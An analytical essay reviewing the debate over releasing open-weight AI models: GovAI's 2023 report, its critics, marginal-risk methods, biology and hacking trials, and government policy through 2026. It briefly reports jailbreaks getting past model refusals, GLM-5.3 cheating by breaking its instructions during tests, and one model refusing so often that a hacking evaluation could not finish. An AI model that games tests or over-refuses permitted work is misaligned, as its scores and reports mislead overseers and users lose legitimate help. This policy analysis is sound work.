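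In June 2026, for example, the US government barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models (Lambert and Xu, 2026, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*). According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the dispute concerned a jailbreak (a way past the model's safeguards) whose severity Anthropic contested. Anthropic complied within hours, and the models went offline. About two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary allowed roughly 100 vetted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5, the public version, stayed offline. A successor, Fable 5.1, was publicly available by the start of September.

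Seger and colleagues value this power to withdraw a flawed model. Their critics can point out that customers lost a tool overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. Both points seem right, because safety and control here depend on the same ability to cut off access.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open model because its questions set off closed models' security filters, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article. The Council on Foreign Relations had called Project Glasswing an "elite and limited commercial consortium". When GLM-5.3 came out, Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too.

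The same *MIT Technology Review* article, published in October 2026, cites Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, who says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good. The 2023 report also took this concern seriously, but this is the benefit its proposed alternatives are least able to provide. An assembly or a regulator can give people a say in what AI companies do, but open weights let people keep using a model without a particular company's consent.

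That independence has limits. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. People can keep the model they have, but they still depend on a well-funded company for the next one. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Users elsewhere may therefore be exchanging dependence on American companies for dependence on Chinese ones.

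### How much time withholding weights buys

If open developers soon match a closed model, keeping its weights private only delays the spread of its abilities. AISI estimated this delay for hacking by finding which older closed models performed about as well as new open ones. It tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared models on an index of general ability.

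| What the test measures | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days when its weights came out |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025, so the lag in hacking seems to have shrunk. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them and they lack active defenders. The general figures show no steady trend. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days behind in 2026. All these figures count from the public release of closed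 models, which companies may have had privately for some time before that.

A model that is slightly behind the leading models overall can also be further behind in a dangerous skill. The Decoder reports that British and American government institutes found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at hacking, and that it could not complete the hardest levels of a test based on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser.

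Estimates of how long other models took to match Mythos Preview vary by skill. According to SecureWorld's headline, GLM-5.2 matched it at finding bugs by about the start of July. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with a similar ability to build complete attacks had arrived, and gave GLM-5.3 as their example. Barry's figure of six or seven months suggests a longer delay, because counting back that far from GLM-5.3's August release gives a date in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

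Withholding weights therefore probably gives defenders between two and seven months of what AISI calls "preparation time" at present, if other developers keep publishing theirs. That time is valuable when defenders can use it, as Glasswing's members did to find 10,000 flaws, though people still have to install the repairs. A few months would help much less against a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine or treatment usually takes longer. For dangers like that, a delay by one company matters less than whether every capable developer withholds the ability.

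### Competition from open developers

The short lag also bears on a forecast by Seger and colleagues. They expected advances at the frontier to come almost exclusively from leading labs, and thought a shortage of money and computing power would limit competitive pressure from open-source developers. The first part has held up reasonably well. According to *MIT Technology Review*, closed models held the top eight places on a prominent ranking in October 2026.

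The second part has not. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and describes fears that cheap open models will destroy the leading labs' profit margins. On tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

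Seger and colleagues were right that volunteers and academics would struggle to pay for training leading models. But the pressure on prices came from companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which could afford to train large models and chose to publish the weights. A rival can force prices down with a model that is good enough for much of the work, even if it isn't the best. Open release has therefore done more to spread the profits from AI than Seger and colleagues expected, and a rule against opening the most capable models would now have a higher economic cost than it seemed to in 2023.

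## Was the evidence good enough, and what have critics and governments made of it?

Seger and colleagues name biological weapons among their gravest concerns, but they did no experiments and relied on other people's work to show that language models could help make such weapons. In November 2023, a writer who uses the name 1a3orn checked that work in *Propaganda or Science*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that follows every citation about biological risk the writer could find in the report.

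### Following the citations

1a3orn proposed two tests for any claim that an open model makes biological weapons easier to build. Under the substitution test, the model must provide something people can't easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder achieves nothing, because the explanation is in encyclopedias. Under the blocker test, a lack of information must be a real obstacle. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium. If materials and laboratory work made up 99.9% of the difficulty of building a biological weapon, a chatbot's information would hardly matter.

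Seger and colleagues knew of the substitution test, since they quote a comparison with internet access, but 1a3orn found that their sources mostly failed it. Seger and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 could re-engineer harmful compounds, though OpenAI itself reported that information on the compounds was already public. They also cited a tester who got GPT-4 to order a new molecule after connecting it to a literature search, a chemical database and a synthesis planner. The order was for something similar to a cancer drug. For the claim that models could help non-experts, they cited an overview of AI and biological misuse that left open whether chatbots taught dangerous biology any better than search engines.

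In the one relevant experiment, students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and gave some advice about obtaining them. But no group of students tried the same task with a search engine, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. Seger and colleagues cite this experiment twice, and two of their other sources also rely on it.

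The remaining evidence came from Anthropic, whose models biosecurity experts had questioned for more than 150 hours. The company concluded that an unprotected model could help an attacker work faster than the internet alone would allow. It thought the effect was small in 2023 but could become serious within two to three years. 1a3orn considered this the best evidence in the report, but only Anthropic could see the data behind it.

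1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI and several of the organisations behind the cited work, and suspected that it was paying for a conclusion. Someone at another organisation that Open Philanthropy funded replied that it left its grantees largely free to choose their research. The funding is a good reason to check the citations, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong. The experiment did not support the claim because it had no control group.

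### Which models was the report about?

1a3orn described the report as an argument for banning powerful open models. Several readers objected, quoting footnote 30, in which Seger and colleagues deny claiming that existing models are too risky. One of the report's co-authors joined the discussion and accepted that some criticism was valid, both of the biological literature the report cited and of how strongly it made its case.

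1a3orn conceded that they had paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but replied that the report shifts between the two. Taken literally, footnote 30 makes the first recommendation almost a tautology, because nobody thinks a developer should open-source a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. Yet Seger and colleagues also propose specific work for standards bodies and governments, which would be odd if dangerous models were only a distant possibility.

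The text supports this complaint. In footnote 30, the authors decline to predict how risky the next generation will be, but more than twenty pages earlier, just after Anthropic's findings on biology, they urge developers and policymakers to prepare for that generation now. More burdensome precautions need stronger evidence. A plausible worry is enough to justify testing a model before release, but a licensing system that could keep a model from the public needs a stronger case, and the report offers much the same evidence for both.

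Some of the missing evidence may have been secret. An employee of the non-profit SecureBio said that researchers in the field often hold information they think would be dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for laws based on secret evidence should be beyond reproach in everything it does publish, and should pay people who disagree with it to help test its claims. That seems reasonable when the public is being asked to trust evidence it can't see.

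A researcher who worked on a later SecureBio experiment, which also lacked a search-engine group, admitted that this was a weakness. But the researcher asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years. If a model can tutor someone through an experiment, it offers more than a textbook containing the same facts. This is a good reply to the substitution test but a weaker one to the blocker test, because drug companies already have laboratories and trained staff.

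### Risk compared with what?

Three months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned similar objections into a general method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define the marginal risk of open models as the risk these models add beyond that already posed by closed models or existing tools such as web search. The 25 authors included staff of EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Meta and the Open Source Initiative, all of which had published open models or promoted openness. Two authors, Stella Biderman and Peter Cihon, had commented on a draft of GovAI's report.

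Kapoor and colleagues applied the six-step method to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse. They chose GovAI's report as the study on cyberattacks.

| Step | What an analysis should establish | Verdict on the report's treatment of cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | Partial: it describes malware broadly but names no attackers |
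| Existing risk | How much harm occurs without open models | Absent |
| Existing defences | How well current protections work | Partial: it mentions measures such as bug bounties |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add to that harm | Absent: it makes no comparison with closed models or the internet |
| Ease of defence | Whether defenders can adapt to the new risk | Partial: it doesn't consider using AI for defence |
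| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Absent for cyberattacks |

Kapoor and colleagues judged six of the seven studies incomplete. They add that an incomplete analysis can't show an increased risk by itself, though it isn't necessarily flawed. Their judgment of GovAI's report is accurate but a little harsh, since the passage on cyberattacks is one paragraph in a survey of many dangers.

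Kapoor and colleagues also ran two analyses of their own. They found considerable marginal risk from open image generators, which people were already using to make sexual images of others without consent. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same tools. But they said this judgment depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved.

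A finding about the models of early 2024 can't refute a claim about later ones. Kapoor and colleagues recognised that the risk would change, and intended analysts to repeat their assessment. But by the time anyone documents attacks with an open model, its developer can no longer withdraw it. Evaluators therefore have to compare the model with the internet and with models people already have before it is released. Seger and colleagues had recommended thorough testing before release but gave no baseline for it, which Kapoor and colleagues supply.

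### Trials with a control group

Researchers soon began to make the comparison 1a3orn had asked for. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024, one by OpenAI. Both found that, compared with the internet, language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack.

Anthropic got a different result with a newer model, Claude Opus 4. At the model's launch in May 2025, the company reported a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those who could also use Opus 4. The groups were small, and each figure had a margin of error of 13 points, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Anthropic released the model with the protections of its third safety level, the one that had most concerned Seger and colleagues, because it could no longer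 rule out that the model needed them.

Assessing a written plan can show whether a model is a better source of information than the internet, but not whether a lack of information was the obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either language models or the internet alone, and set them tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with no benefit.

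So 1a3orn's blocker test looks well chosen. In mid-2025, AI seems to have made planning easier for novices without getting most of them through the laboratory work. The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills, or about later models. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky biology or hacking tasks it was given, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

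### The dispute over GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, gave critics and supporters of open release a specific model to argue about. Z.ai deliberately trained it to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

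Anthropic's report of September 2026 tested whether GLM-5.3 could also build attacks. It produced working ones in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Fasano and colleagues found that the simple tricks that got past GLM-5.3's refusals did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though it could help defenders too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

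This is much closer to a marginal-risk analysis than anything GovAI could cite in 2023, because it compares an open model directly with closed ones. It comes from a competitor of Z.ai, but others had raised similar concerns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose company also competes with Z.ai, warned in August that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks. In separate tests it cheated by breaking its instructions, which can inflate a model's scores.

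Earlier tests of another open model, Kimi K3, were somewhat reassuring. In those tests, which British and American testers ran in July, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. But GLM-5.3, released a few weeks later, was far better at building attacks.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, replied to Anthropic on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the overall risk, because a month is short and an attacker with a private copy leaves the developer no record. Without records, people who warn about open models also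 struggle to prove that attacks are happening, so the evidence of marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues demand is hardest to get for models that nobody can monitor.

### What governments were asked to do

The fifth recommendation is that governments should oversee open models, because developers may not assess risks properly or act on the results. Seger and colleagues discuss two main tools, liability and regulation.

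Liability would let people harmed by a model sue its developer for harm that the developer should have foreseen or could have avoided with reasonable care. Existing law might already allow this through claims for negligence, defective design or abnormally dangerous activities. A developer could defend itself by showing that it had tested the model and kept the ability to limit harm after release, but developers who publish weights give up that ability. It is also hard to prove that a model caused an attack when a criminal carried it out. The report cites a 1999 ruling against gun manufacturers in New York to support the idea that a company can be liable for crimes committed with its product. The state's highest court decided in 2001 that the manufacturers did not owe the victims a duty of reasonable care, so the precedent is much weaker than the citation suggests.

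Regulation can take effect before release, which matters most for model weights because nobody can recall them afterwards. Governments could require developers to assess risks, report dangerous abilities and give official auditors access, and could enforce these rules with licences before release or fines after it. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that regulation costs more to comply with than liability. They see liability as an addition to regulation and do not recommend a particular mix.

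Critics doubt that such measures would stop short of a ban. In the discussion of 1a3orn's review, one commenter argued that if governments in 1995 had required anyone releasing open-source software to insure against catastrophe, there would be almost no open-source industry today. The commenter was attacking a proposal from SecureBio, but strict liability could have a similar effect on small developers. A rule that applied only above a high level of capability would spare most of them. The DeepLearning.AI column *when guardrails go wrong* rejects licensing altogether and accuses closed developers of lobbying to hamstring their open competitors. Lawfare repeats an Axios source's claim that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies ask the Trump administration to ban open-weight models.

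### What governments did

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published that report in July 2024. The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but it did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against set thresholds, and act if models crossed them. Its view of the current evidence was close to Kapoor and colleagues', but it also allowed for Seger and colleagues' concern that future models might be too dangerous to release openly.

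President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models. The monitoring has continued in some form. CAISI (2026) finished assessing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release, and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it launched. Such assessments inform the government about models people can already download, but they can't replace a test before release, and American regulators have little power to demand one from a Chinese company. California has come closer to what GovAI proposed. Under a law signed in September 2025, the largest AI developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, whether or not they release their weights.

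By October 2026, the American debate was about whether to restrict open models or build more of them. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants more open American models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who urges caution. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips used to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

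The European Union has gone further towards mandatory assessment. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than a certain amount of computation. Developers of models that pose this risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, even if they give the weights away. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act empowered the European Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. The Act makes something like GovAI's second recommendation compulsory without banning open release. It also covers foreign developers who offer their models in Europe, although a fine would not remove copies already downloaded there.
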